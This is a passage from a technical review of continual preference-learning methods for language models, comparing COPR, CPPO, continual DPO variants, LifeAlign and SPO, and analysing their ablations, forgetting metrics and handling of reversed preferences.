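The comparison between COPR and CPPO is uneven because only COPR replays old data. An ablated version of COPR without the constraints, which like CPPO uses no old data, scored 0.712 on TIL-HF, 0.030 below CPPO. That gap is only slightly larger than CPPO's spread of 0.025, so it isn't decisive, but it suggests that COPR's lead over CPPO on this benchmark depends on the stored sample.

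A developer who has to delete old data would be choosing among CPPO, EWC and similar methods, and their results on TIL-HF are too close to rank.

Replay gives COPR and DPO the same sample, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may not have been tuned equally. The 2024 version reports a sensitivity analysis for COPR's two main settings, in which the defaults gave the best average score. Neither paper reports a similar search for the baselines.

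### An upper bound that methods can exceed

On DIL-HF, CPPO scored 0.890 and Iterated RLHF, the supposed upper bound, scored 0.879, a difference well within the noise. COPR attributes the result to the instability of PPO, which was also the explanation for a similar result in CPPO's original experiment.

Retraining on everything can be an upper bound only for the same learning algorithm. It shows what that algorithm achieves without forgetting, but a different algorithm may learn better. On TIL-HF, supervised learning on all tasks together reached 0.749, and DER++ came close with a small sample of the old data (0.743). DPO and COPR passed that bound with 5% of the old data, which is expected because they also learn from rejected responses.

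The corresponding bound for COPR would be a policy that fits the COPR targets for all three tasks with full access to the data. The team didn't run this, so the cost of keeping only 5% is unknown. The 2024 version does compare sample sizes:

| Old data COPR stores | Average on TIL-HF | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.764 | −0.041 |
| 2% | 0.778 | −0.022 |
| 5% | 0.774 | −0.029 |
| 10% | 0.784 | −0.019 |

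The COPR paper concludes that the method isn't notably sensitive to the amount of replay. This is fair for the average score, and COPR with only 1% replay matched DPO with 5%. But forgetting was about twice as high with 1% replay as with 10%, so a developer who cares mainly about preserving old behaviour has a reason to store more data.

### Why CPPO and COPR change places

CPPO performs worse than COPR on TIL-HF, where the kind of task changes, and slightly better on DIL-HF, where only the subject matter changes. The COPR team attributes this to CPPO's single reward model, and describes MAS, which protects that model from forgetting, as weaker in task-incremental settings. On TIL-HF, the reward model has to score answers, then summaries, then film reviews, while MAS resists changes to it. On DIL-HF, it always judges answers to questions, so what it learned earlier remains useful.

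The scores on the last task give this some support. Training ended with film reviews, so the policy could not have forgotten them, yet CPPO scored 0.649 against COPR's 0.680 and Iterated RLHF's 0.692. That looks more like difficulty learning the new task, which a reward model that is too rigid or inaccurate would cause. However, Iterated RLHF's scores on this task are too noisy to serve as a reference.

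The team reports no accuracy figures for CPPO's reward model on either benchmark. They could have tested the explanation by giving CPPO a reward model trained on all three tasks. Without that test, it is just as plausible that CPPO's retention penalty, which it measures only on new prompts, prevents less forgetting when the tasks differ. Consistent with this, CPPO forgot more on TIL-HF, where its backward transfer was −0.031, than on DIL-HF, where it was −0.013.

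CPPO leads on DIL-HF because it learns better, as it did in its original experiment, not because it forgets less. COPR forgot almost nothing (−0.001). CPPO forgot slightly more but scored higher throughout the sequence, with an average incremental score of 0.894 against COPR's 0.872.

### What COPR remembers

On TIL-HF, RRHF (−0.011) and supervised training with EWC (−0.013) scored better than COPR (−0.019) on backward transfer, which measures forgetting. The gap between COPR and EWC is 0.006 and EWC's spread is 0.005, so it is unclear which of the two forgets less.

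The team thinks RRHF retains more because its ranking loss falls to zero once a pair is in the right order, which keeps it from overfitting the replayed pairs. This also keeps RRHF from learning how strongly people prefer a response. Its average score is among the lowest on TIL-HF, so it also has less to forget. RRHF and COPR are practically equal on the forgetting measure, at 0.018 and 0.019.

COPR's advantage over DPO in backward transfer is also fragile. In the 2024 version, COPR scored −0.029, worse than DPO's −0.024. The final version of COPR, with its new loss and reward, improved to −0.019, while DPO's score stayed the same. The resulting gap of 0.005 is about the size of the spread.

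The published metrics also show how much each method forgot on the first task. With $a_{k,j}$ as the score on task $j$ after training on task $k$, the definitions combine to give the average question-answering score over the first two stages:

$$\frac{a_{1,1}+a_{2,1}}{2} = 3\,\mathrm{AIA}_3 - \mathrm{AA}_3 - \frac{a_{3,1}+a_{3,2}}{2} + \mathrm{BWT}_3.$$

COPR's initial question answering score was $2.541 - 0.778 - 0.828 - 0.019 \approx 0.917$, compared with about 0.865 for DPO with replay. After training on film reviews, COPR scored 0.866 on question answering and DPO scored 0.828, so COPR's lead shrank from about 0.052 to 0.038. Question answering still accounts for nearly two thirds of COPR's final overall lead. COPR seems to learn the first task better than DPO but then forget more of it.

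### What the ablations show

The team removed or replaced parts of COPR on TIL-HF:

| Variant | Average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Full COPR | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| Without the supervised loss | 0.772 | −0.017 |
| All multipliers fixed at 1 | 0.759 | −0.028 |
| Constraints replaced by replay | 0.752 | −0.025 |
| Without the fitting loss on the new task | 0.733 | −0.044 |
| Without constraints | 0.712 | −0.056 |

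Access to old data matters more than the constraints. Adding ordinary replay to the version without constraints recovers 0.040 of the 0.066 it lost, or about 60%. The constraints account for the remaining 0.026.

The ablations also show that almost all of COPR's lead over DPO with replay depends on its multipliers. With the multipliers fixed at 1, COPR's average score is 0.759, compared with 0.758 for DPO with replay, even though this variant keeps the fixed targets and bounded rewards that distinguish COPR from DPO.

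The team concludes that adjusting the strength of the constraints works better than fixing it. Their sensitivity analysis, published in the 2024 version, makes this hard to believe. When they cut the multipliers' step size from 0.001 to 0.0001, COPR scored 0.772, almost the same as the default's 0.774 and clearly above the 0.761 with fixed multipliers. At that step size, even a large constant violation of 5 would raise a multiplier from 1 to only about 1.25 over 400 steps. If adaptation caused the gain, nearly removing it should have removed the gain too.

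The gain is therefore more likely to come from the multipliers' unreported starting value, which would act as a better constant weight on old tasks. DPO with replay could also use such a weight. Running COPR with the multipliers fixed at several values would show whether this explanation is right.

### Other orders and other models

In the 2024 version, the team also tested COPR on the TIL-HF tasks in four different orders. The final average ranged from 0.762 to 0.784, which the team takes as evidence of robustness. Backward transfer varied more, from −0.006 when the sequence ended with question answering to −0.049 when it began with summarization. Replacing Llama-7B with three other models of similar size gave averages between 0.751 and 0.796. These tests show that COPR still works in these settings, but not whether it still outperforms the baselines, which the team did not run.

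### Did COPR avoid preference collapse?

The team's most direct evidence that DPO with replay causes preference collapse is a plot of the probability gap between preferred and rejected responses in the stored sample. Under DPO, the gap widened considerably as training moved on to new tasks, which fits the argument that replay amplifies DPO's preferences. The plotted gaps are in the tenths, far larger than the probability of any full answer, so they are presumably averages over tokens.

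The team also measured the variety of the generated text:

| Source | Distinct word pairs | Vocabulary variety (MSTTR) | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.686 | 0.693 | 6.530 | 0.102 |
| COPR | 0.661 | 0.704 | 6.322 | 0.097 |
| RRHF with replay | 0.497 | 0.599 | 5.146 | 0.142 |
| DPO with replay | 0.419 | 0.541 | 4.276 | 0.192 |

On all four measures of text diversity, COPR is close to the human text and DPO is furthest from it. The distinct word pairs metric is the share of two-word sequences that aren't repeats. MSTTR is the share of different words in a passage, averaged over segments of equal length. Entropy is higher when a text spreads its probability over more words. Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's outputs are to each other, so lower is better.

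These large differences suggest that DPO with replay wrote repetitive text. The paper gives no figures for the model before preference training or for DPO after a single task, so the repetition could come from DPO itself, the replay or the sequence of tasks. The paper also doesn't report output length, which affects the count of distinct word pairs.

Preference collapse also means the loss of minority preferences, which none of these measures detects. A policy could write varied prose while always giving the majority's answer. Testing for this loss would require prompts on which people disagree, a record of how many people favoured each response, and a comparison of those shares with how often the policy gives each response. The benchmarks have only rankings with a single winner.

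### Ratings by GPT-4 and people

Finally, GPT-4 and human assessors rated responses from COPR, DPO and RRHF from 1 to 5 on relevance, helpfulness, correctness, coherence and safety. GPT-4 scored each pair of responses in both orders to cancel any bias toward the response shown first. Both sets of ratings favoured COPR, and DPO was especially weak on coherence. The paper charts the ratings but does not give exact values, the number of prompts or the number of assessors.

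The human ratings aren't an independent check, because the team describes the human evaluation as "modified based on the results of the GPT-4 assessment". The team also changed the coherence criterion between versions. In 2024 they asked GPT-4 whether the text was fluent and grammatical, and in the final version they ask about repeated or uncommon characters instead. They did this to catch answers damaged by overfitting, the fault they expected in DPO.

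The printed examples give reason to treat the GPT-4 ratings with caution. Two of COPR's three sample summaries repeat the Reddit post's title almost word for word. One of them adds only "I'm looking for advice", and GPT-4 gave it a perfect 5. In another example, COPR continues a review of John Huston's film of *The Dead* with regret that Huston's next film was *The Dead*, and GPT-4 gave that continuation 4.75. The examples are identical in the 2024 and final versions, although the team changed COPR's loss and reward in between, so they illustrate the older method.

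## How do continual versions of DPO retain earlier preferences?

In COPR's experiments DPO was only a baseline, but several teams have built continual methods directly on it, and the same quantity appears in all of them. For a ranked pair, let the margin $m_\theta$ be the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and let $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference policy's margin on the same pair. The DPO loss on that pair is

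$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

The reference policy contributes one number per preference pair to the DPO loss. Continual methods differ in which model they use to compute that number, which pairs they include in the loss, and how they weight those pairs.

### Moving the reference policy

The simplest approach, sequential DPO, trains on each dataset in turn and uses the latest checkpoint $\pi_{t-1}$ as both the starting point and the reference. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) chained DPO runs this way at Meta in *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*, and described repeated DPO updates as common industrial practice.

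On paper this procedure forgets nothing. The ideal policy for stage $t$ is the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward, and the reference is itself the ideal policy of the stage before. Unrolling the chain gives

$$\pi^*_t(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\cdots+r_t(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

so every earlier reward stays in the target at full strength. If the developer kept the supervised model $\pi_0$ as the reference throughout, the ideal policy for stage $t$ would contain only $r_t$.

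Real training falls short of the formula because the formula covers every prompt and response, while the loss covers only the pairs in $\mathcal{D}_t$. The policy can therefore drift on old pairs, just as it can under the KL penalty. Even on new prompts, the reference constrains the policy less than the KL penalty does in PPO-based RLHF. That penalty is computed on the policy's current outputs, so it rises when the policy develops a new habit, whereas DPO uses the reference only on the two stored responses. Once the reference is updated to a policy that has lost some of its earlier preferences, no term in the loss records them.

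### Replaying old pairs

Experience replay puts old pairs back into the loss. If a share $\rho$ of each batch comes from the stored sample $\mathcal{R}$, the objective becomes

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_t) + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\mathcal{R}),$$

and $\rho$ sets how strongly old preferences count. With $\rho = 0.2$ and five earlier tasks equally represented in the sample, each old task gets 4% of the loss.

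The effect of replay depends on which reference the old pairs use. Suppose stage 1 raised a pair's score difference, $\beta(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}})$, to 2, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 7.4 when $\beta = 1$. If the reference then moves to the new checkpoint, the difference resets to 0 and the pair's training weight returns to 0.5, as though the policy had never trained on it. If a second stage raises the difference to 2 again, the total factor becomes 55, and a third brings it to about 400. This is one way replay could produce the widening gaps reported in the COPR paper.

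If stage 2 kept the original reference, the same pair would start with a weight of 0.12, which would rise to 0.27 if the difference slipped to 1. Replay would then mostly restore preferences the policy had begun to forget, and the developer would need to store only one extra number per pair, the original reference margin. However, a well-learned pair would get little protection until the policy started to forget it.

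DPO with replay performed nearly as well as COPR on the COPR paper's own benchmark, so it is the most important baseline for more elaborate continual DPO methods to beat.

### Fast-slow chasing

Qi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Online DPO*, trained two copies of the adjustable weights at different speeds. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Both adapters sit on the same frozen model, and the fast one has twice the learning rate of the slow one. With $\theta^F$ and $\theta^S$ for the fast and slow adapters, their losses are

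$$\mathcal{L}(\theta^F) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta^F) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FS}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta^S) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta^S) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FS}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FS}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_F - m_S)\big)\big].$$

The shared term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FS}}$ is a DPO loss in which the slow adapter is the reference for the fast one. Minimising it widens the fast adapter's margin beyond the slow one's. The term has the opposite sign in the slow adapter's loss, so training the slow adapter widens its margin relative to the fast one's. Every $k$ steps (5 or 10 in the experiments), the program compares the two adapters' DPO losses and swaps their roles if the slow adapter has the lower loss.

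The extra term keeps training going after ordinary DPO has nearly stopped. When a pair's score difference reaches 2, DPO's gradient on that difference has shrunk to 0.12 in magnitude. If the two adapters agree on the pair and $\alpha = 0.7$, the extra term adds $0.7\times 0.5 = 0.35$, making the total about four times as large. Qi and colleagues count this as an advantage because it prevents vanishing gradients. However, the shrinking gradient also stops DPO from widening the gap between two responses indefinitely, so the extra term could make preference collapse worse.

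These losses contain no term for earlier preferences. The online form, OFS-DPO, is a method for learning one stream of preferences faster. It was tested on three single tasks, with GPT-4 comparing each response with the dataset's preferred one. OFS-DPO won 57% of these comparisons for positive film reviews (DPO won 49%), 22% for summaries (DPO 19%) and 23% for dialogue (DPO 19%). These results are for the smaller of two adapter sizes, and each evaluation used 120 test prompts.

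The paper's theory doesn't establish that using two adapters lowers regret, the amount by which the policy's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed parameters. The main theorem shows that a lower bound on regret is smaller with two adapters, which allows for lower regret but doesn't guarantee it. The bound is smaller because the proof uses a looser inequality for the two-adapter case.

#### Combining adapters across tasks

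Retention comes in only with the continual form, COFS-DPO. After training on task 1, the developer keeps the fast adapter $\theta^F_1$ and a small random sample of the data. The task 2 adapters start from $\theta^F_1$ and train on task 2 alone, after which the developer keeps a second sample. The last step searches for two numbers between 0 and 1, here called $w_1$ and $w_2$, that make the combined adapter

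$$\theta = w_1\theta^F_1 + w_2\theta^F_2$$

perform best on the two samples together. Old preferences therefore have no weight in the loss during task 2. The saved adapter carries them, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ set their strength.

Training on task 2 starts from the task 1 adapter, so the task 2 adapter equals $\theta^F_1$ plus a change $\delta$. The weighted sum of the two adapters is therefore $(w_1+w_2)\,\theta^F_1 + w_2\,\delta$. The weights can add up to more than 1, so the search can scale the old adapter above its trained size as well as balance it against the new one.

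Qi and colleagues tested this on the two groups of Reddit posts from CPPO's experiment, with a GPT-J judge trained in the same way. Their baselines included plain DPO, six restrained versions of PPO and the heuristic version of CPPO, but not COPR, the learned version of CPPO, or DPO with replay. These are their judge scores with the smaller adapters:

| Model | Method | Task 1, after task 1 | Task 1, final | Task 2, final |
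|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | DPO | 5.750 | 5.773 | 4.785 |
| GPT-2 small | CPPO, heuristic | 5.059 | 5.410 | 4.629 |
| GPT-2 small | COFS-DPO | 5.756 | 6.398 | 5.641 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 5.809 | 5.816 | 5.473 |
| Llama 3 8B | CPPO, heuristic | 5.121 | 5.449 | 5.318 |
| Llama 3 8B | COFS-DPO | 5.867 | 7.285 | 7.094 |

None of the methods showed any forgetting. Even plain sequential DPO improved slightly on task 1 while training on task 2, so this benchmark is a weak test of whether a method prevents forgetting. COFS-DPO's lead over DPO is also larger on the newest task than on the earlier one (0.856 versus 0.625 for GPT-2, and 1.621 versus 1.469 for Llama 3).

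The fast-slow training seems to contribute little here. After task 1, COFS-DPO led DPO by only 0.006 with GPT-2 and 0.058 with Llama 3, while the spread over five trials was at least 0.12. Nearly all of the gain appeared after the second task and the combination step. Surprisingly, a mixture of two adapters beat the task 1 adapter on task 1 by 0.64, perhaps because the search can scale up the old adapter. Applying the same search to two ordinary DPO adapters would test whether fast-slow training matters, and rescaling a single DPO adapter would test whether the second adapter does.

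COFS-DPO can store a small sample because it uses the sample only to choose two numbers. With 100 stored examples across both tasks, GPT-2 finished with scores of 5.988 on task 1 and 5.156 on task 2, and the scores stopped improving at 500 examples. The DPO baseline stored no examples, so part of COFS-DPO's lead may come simply from having old data.

### LifeAlign's weighting of pairs

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, combined replay with two other changes, one to the DPO loss and one to the way each task's adapter joins the model. The new loss, focalized preference optimization (FPO), multiplies the DPO loss by a gate. Writing $r = \beta(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}})$,

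$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FPO}} = -\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)^2\,\log\sigma(r).$$

The gate shrinks towards 0 when the policy already strongly prefers the right response and approaches 1 when it strongly prefers the wrong one. Li and colleagues want training to leave well-learned pairs alone and concentrate on those the policy gets wrong.

The gate also depends on $r$, so its value alone doesn't show how hard training pushes on a pair. The push is the rate at which the loss falls as $r$ rises, which works out at

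$$(1-\sigma)^2\big[(1-\sigma) - 2\sigma\log\sigma\big], \qquad \sigma = \sigma(r),$$

compared with $1-\sigma$ for DPO. Consider four pairs:

| Pair | $r$ | Gate | DPO push | FPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair, well learned | 2 | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| Old pair, partly forgotten | 1 | 0.072 | 0.27 | 0.053 |
| New pair | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Pair in the wrong order | −2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.08 |

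Li and colleagues say that the gate stays close to 1 for new pairs, which would make FPO nearly the same as DPO on them. But at $r = 0$, where a new pair normally starts, the gate is 0.25 and the gradient is 60% of DPO's.

In a batch with 80 new pairs at $r = 0$ and 20 replayed pairs at $r = 2$, the replayed pairs supply about 5.6% of the total push under DPO and about 0.4% under FPO. FPO thus protects old preferences mainly by not overtraining them. This addresses the problem with replay described in the COPR paper, but it also weakens replay as a defence against drift. When an old pair's $r$ falls from 2 to 1, DPO pushes it back five times as hard as FPO does.

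The gate can differ between old and new pairs only if the reference model stays fixed. Li and colleagues describe the reference as the "unadapted" model, which fits that requirement. If each stage used the latest checkpoint as the reference, every replayed pair would start at $r = 0$ and get the same gate as a new pair.

LifeAlign adds a random 20% of each finished task's data to a fixed-size replay buffer and removes the oldest examples when the buffer is full. In a long sequence of tasks, the earliest preferences would therefore be the first to stop being replayed.

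### LifeAlign's memory consolidation

The second change comes after training on a task. The developer edits the adapter's update in two steps before adding it to the permanent weights. Li and colleagues call the update short-term memory and the permanent weights long-term memory.

The first step removes noise. Singular value decomposition splits each matrix in the update into components and measures the size of each. The method keeps just enough of the largest components to account for at least 90% of the total squared size and discards the rest.

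The second step limits interference. The program flattens the cleaned update into a vector $u$ and finds the part of it, $u_{\parallel}$, that lies in the space spanned by the edited updates from all earlier tasks. The remainder, $u_{\perp}$, is perpendicular to that space. The update that joins the permanent weights is

$$u_{\perp} + \lambda\,u_{\parallel}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

Suppose the only earlier update points along the first axis and the new update is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The edited update is then $(0.3,\,0.8)$. A new update of $(-0.6,\,0.8)$, which partly undoes the earlier one, would become $(-0.3,\,0.8)$.

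Li and colleagues describe $u_{\parallel}$ as the part that conflicts with earlier learning, but the method halves it even when the new update reinforces the old one. They found that performance peaked at $\lambda = 0.5$, and explain that lower values preserve too little prior knowledge while higher values constrain new learning. Their formula implies the reverse, since a lower $\lambda$ removes more of the new update. Performance may drop at low values because $u_{\parallel}$ contains learning useful to both old and new tasks.

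The effect of this step depends on how much the updates overlap. In the sequential DPO runs that Bhandari and colleagues analysed, the average cosine between the two stages' directions was at most 0.028. At a cosine of 0.028, halving $u_{\parallel}$ would change an update by about 1.4% of its length. LifeAlign's tasks may produce updates that overlap far more, or most of the benefit may come from the noise removal. The published ablation removes both steps together, so it can't separate their effects.

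### What LifeAlign retained

The benchmark has six tasks in sequence: following instructions, answering questions as human experts do, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety, and truthfulness. Li and colleagues trained the main policy, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each task with supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. The supervised stage had a learning rate 20 times higher than the preference stage, so it may account for much of both the learning and the forgetting.

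Two of the three scores, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, measure overlap with a reference answer. The third is DeepSeek-V3's rating of each response against the reference. None of them measures whether the policy still ranks the old preference pairs correctly.

The baselines included the team's own re-implementation of CPPO, but not COPR. The paper describes the same supervised and DPO stages for every baseline, so it is unclear how much of CPPO's PPO procedure the team kept. The re-implementation also used a threshold of 1.0 standard deviation and an upper bound of 2.0 on the weights, instead of CPPO's published settings of 0.85 and 2.5.

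An extended version of *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports final scores for each task. Together with backward transfer, these show how well each method learned the five earlier tasks and how much it retained. The figures below are averages calculated from those scores, in percent. Replay here means DPO with a buffer of 3,000 examples, which supplied 20% of the training data for each new task.

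| Measure | Method | Newest task | Earlier five, just after learning each | Earlier five, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek rating | Replay | 64.9 | 52.6 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek rating | CPPO | 68.9 | 51.7 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek rating | LifeAlign | 73.4 | 52.9 | 54.2 |
| BLEU-4 | Replay | 39.4 | 25.7 | 19.4 |
| BLEU-4 | CPPO | 44.1 | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| BLEU-4 | LifeAlign | 54.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| ROUGE-L | Replay | 38.9 | 22.4 | 22.0 |
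| ROUGE-L | CPPO | 43.1 | 17.3 | 13.1 |
| ROUGE-L | LifeAlign | 50.3 | 20.3 | 21.7 |

The DeepSeek ratings are much better evidence of retention for LifeAlign than the original experiments gave for CPPO or COPR. LifeAlign and replay learned the earlier tasks about equally well, but LifeAlign finished 8.3 points ahead on them, almost entirely because of replay's forgetting. LifeAlign also leads by 8.4 points on the newest task, which neither method had a chance to forget. BLEU-4 shows a similar pattern. But on ROUGE-L, LifeAlign finished slightly behind replay on the earlier tasks, so its overall lead comes entirely from the newest one.

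LifeAlign's advantage over replay varies a lot with the underlying model. On the DeepSeek ratings averaged over all six tasks, LifeAlign beat replay by 8.3 points with Qwen, 3.5 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 with Mistral 7B. With Mistral, LifeAlign forgot a little, with a backward transfer of −1.74 against −3.51 for replay. The tables don't include variation between runs, so the Mistral result could easily be noise. Reversing the task order with Qwen did not change the ranking, with a backward transfer of 0.51 for LifeAlign, −3.41 for replay and −5.64 for CPPO.

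In the ablation, the new DPO loss, FPO, improved the policy less than memory consolidation did. The policy averaged 49.1 on the DeepSeek ratings with neither change, 51.8 with FPO alone, 55.6 with memory consolidation alone, and 57.4 with both. Most of the gain thus comes from memory consolidation, which edits and merges adapters without using preference data and could equally follow supervised training.

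### Adding one quality at a time

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, addressed a different kind of sequence. Their method, SPO, teaches a model one quality per round, such as helpfulness and then harmlessness, using pairs that people have ranked separately on each quality. The first round is ordinary DPO and turns $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. The second round requires the new policy to keep a minimum reward on the first quality, which leads to the loss

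$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_1) - \alpha_1\beta\,(m_1 - m_0)\Big),$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the margins of $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ on the pair as ranked for the second quality. The term $\beta(m_1-m_0)$ estimates how much better the first round would rate the response that is now preferred, and $\alpha_1$ sets how strongly that estimate counts.

If the same response is better on both qualities, the estimate is positive and the pair gets more training weight. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and an estimate of 1, the starting weight is 0.73 instead of DPO's 0.5. If a different response is better on each quality and the estimate is −1, the starting weight is 0.27. SPO therefore learns new preferences more slowly where they contradict old ones, even though its loss contains no old rankings.

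Sequential DPO's ideal policy already contains the first reward, so SPO counts it more than once. After two rounds, the ideal policy weights the first reward by $1+\alpha_1$ and the second by 1. After three rounds with every $\alpha$ at 0.5, the weights are 2, 1.5 and 1, from the oldest quality to the newest.

Lou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a dataset of 26,900 pairs with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. They mainly compared SPO with sequential DPO, which omits the extra term. The 7-billion-parameter SPO model gave the better answer on 78% to 82% of helpfulness questions but only 41% to 42% of harmlessness questions. At that size, the extra term seems to have improved helpfulness but made the model somewhat less harmless. The 13-billion-parameter SPO model gave the better answer on 82% of helpfulness questions and 54% to 58% of harmlessness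 questions.

The baselines also included DPO on the mixed rankings and Safe RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each quality. They did not include CPPO or COPR. Both rankings cover the same pairs, so the second round reuses the first round's prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether SPO would protect old preferences about prompts that no longer appear.

### φ-DPO and a different meaning of preference

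Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *φ-DPO*, also used the previous checkpoint as DPO's reference, but to reduce forgetting across a series of tasks rather than to learn from successive human rankings. Their models answer questions about images, and the tasks include science questions, locating objects and reading text in pictures. The team constructed the training pairs for existing benchmarks. In each pair, the preferred response keeps earlier abilities while adapting to the new task, and the rejected response is one that a model that forgets would give. The method takes its name from a further change to the loss, which counteracts the effect of some topics being much more common than others in the training data.

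Truong and colleagues argue that a small DPO loss keeps the new model close to the previous one. One of the bounds they prove points the other way. It states that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t-1}\,\|\,\pi_t) \;\ge\; \frac{(\log 2 - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}})^2}{C}$$

for a constant $C$. When the two models are identical, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and the bound is zero. Reducing the loss to 0.1 requires a divergence of at least $0.35/C$, so a lower loss forces the new model further from the old one. Any retention must come from the choice of preferred responses, which already embody the behaviour that the developer wants to keep.

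## What happens when new preferences contradict old ones?

CPPO, COPR and the continual versions of DPO all count the loss of an old preference as a failure. That is right when a developer adds preferences for a new subject, but not when people have changed their minds, because a model that keeps the old preference is then out of date. Papers often call both aims "evolving preferences", but a method that is good at adding preferences can be bad at replacing them.

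Zhang and colleagues motivate CPPO with a case of replacement. As COVID-19 went from its first outbreaks to widespread infection and then herd immunity, government policy and public opinion changed, and they want a model whose behaviour fits the current stage. Yet the goal they formalise is the total reward over all $T$ datasets:

$$\max_\theta\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{S}_t,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_t(x,y)\big].$$

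Suppose the 2020 reward function scores a cautious answer about parties 1 point above a relaxed one, and the 2023 reward function scores it 1 point below. If the prompt is equally common in both datasets, the two answers earn the same total, so the objective doesn't favour the more recent view. If people in 2020 had felt more strongly, the cautious answer would earn the higher total.

*COPR* leaves no room for an old preference that people have dropped. Its ideal objective minimises the sum of the KL divergences from every past optimal policy, with equal weight on each. The paper also treats any conflict between the new objective and an old constraint as catastrophic forgetting.

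The CPPO and COPR benchmarks can't test how the methods handle contradictory preferences, because they divide their data by task or subject and no later stage is meant to overturn an earlier one. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, argues that the main difficulty with changing targets is conflict between preferences, not just forgetting. It presents CPPO and COPR as ways to decide how far new data should override old commitments, but neither method takes the age of a judgement into account.

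### Reversing a preference in COPR

In the earlier example of COPR's target, the policy gives answer A a share of 0.40 and answer B a share of 0.60. Task 1 prefers A, which raises A's target share to 0.83. If the policy fits that target exactly and task 2 then prefers B by the same amount, A's target share goes back to 0.40, because COPR reweights the current policy.

The new target only cancels the old judgement. If A had started with a share of 0.60, its target after the reversal would be 0.60 again, so the policy would still favour A even though people now prefer B.

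The constraint from task 1 makes the reversal harder still. With $s$ for A's share and $\lambda$ for the multiplier, and without the supervised loss, COPR minimises

$$\tfrac12\Big[\log^2\tfrac{s}{0.40}+\log^2\tfrac{1-s}{0.60}\Big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Big[\log^2\tfrac{s}{0.83}+\log^2\tfrac{1-s}{0.17}\Big].$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the minimum is at $s\approx 0.66$, so A is still preferred. The ideal objective gives almost the same compromise, 0.64, so the problem lies in the objective itself, not in the squared loss that COPR uses to approximate it.

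The policy fitted task 1 exactly, so the threshold $d_1$ is zero, and any movement away from 0.83 violates the constraint. At a share of 0.66 the violation is about 0.27, which raises the multiplier. A multiplier of 2 would move the compromise back up to 0.73, but at the 2024 version's default step size, 400 training steps would raise the multiplier from 1 to only about 1.12.

The supervised loss helps the new preference because it raises the probability of B, the best-ranked answer in task 2. At full strength, it lowers A's share to about 0.52, which still slightly favors A. This figure applies if the loss is summed over B's tokens. If the code averages over them instead, as training code often does, the effect on a 50-token answer is negligible and A's share stays near 0.66.

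All of this applies only if the pair is in the buffer. With the 5% default, 19 out of 20 reversed pairs have no stored target, and A's share on those pairs can fall to 0.40, or to about 0.29 with the supervised loss. Preferences on stored pairs may change less than the example suggests. On TIL-HF, a stored pair could have roughly eight times the weight. At that weight and without the supervised loss, the compromise is 0.80, so the reversal has little effect.

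COPR would therefore adopt the new view on most reversed questions and keep the old view on a random few. In practice this split would be less sharp, because all the answers depend on the same weights.

### Reversing a preference in CPPO and DPO

CPPO keeps no old targets, so the outcome depends on its reward model. If the reward model learns the reversal, CPPO treats A as an overfitting response and the policy quickly drops it. But MAS keeps the reward model close to its old scores, which makes the reversal harder to learn. If the reward model still scores A highly, CPPO treats A as a high-performance response and consolidates it.

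Zhang and colleagues' derivation assumes that the old and new reward models agree on old prompts, which is false by definition when preferences reverse. MAS barely reduced the reward model's accuracy on the new Reddit rankings, but those rankings followed the same standard as the old ones, so the result is little evidence of how MAS would handle a reversal.

In sequential DPO, the ideal policy reflects the sum of all the rewards so far, so two opposite judgements of equal strength cancel and A's share returns to 0.40. If the original model stayed the reference throughout, A's share would fall to about 0.08. Updating the reference at each stage therefore helps when preferences accumulate and hinders learning when they change. In practice, training can go past the ideal policy, because DPO's loss on a single pair keeps falling as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly, so longer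 training can make B more likely in both cases.

SPO and LifeAlign resist a reversal more strongly. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, SPO's ideal policy counts the first reward twice and the reversal once, so A's share ends at 0.83, the same as if the preference had never reversed. SPO is intended for separate qualities like helpfulness and harmlessness, where this resistance is useful. LifeAlign's loss concentrates on stored pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. A policy that has learned the reversal ranks the pair wrongly according to its old label, so replay pushes it back towards A. LifeAlign's consolidation step also weakens any part of the new update that undoes an earlier one.

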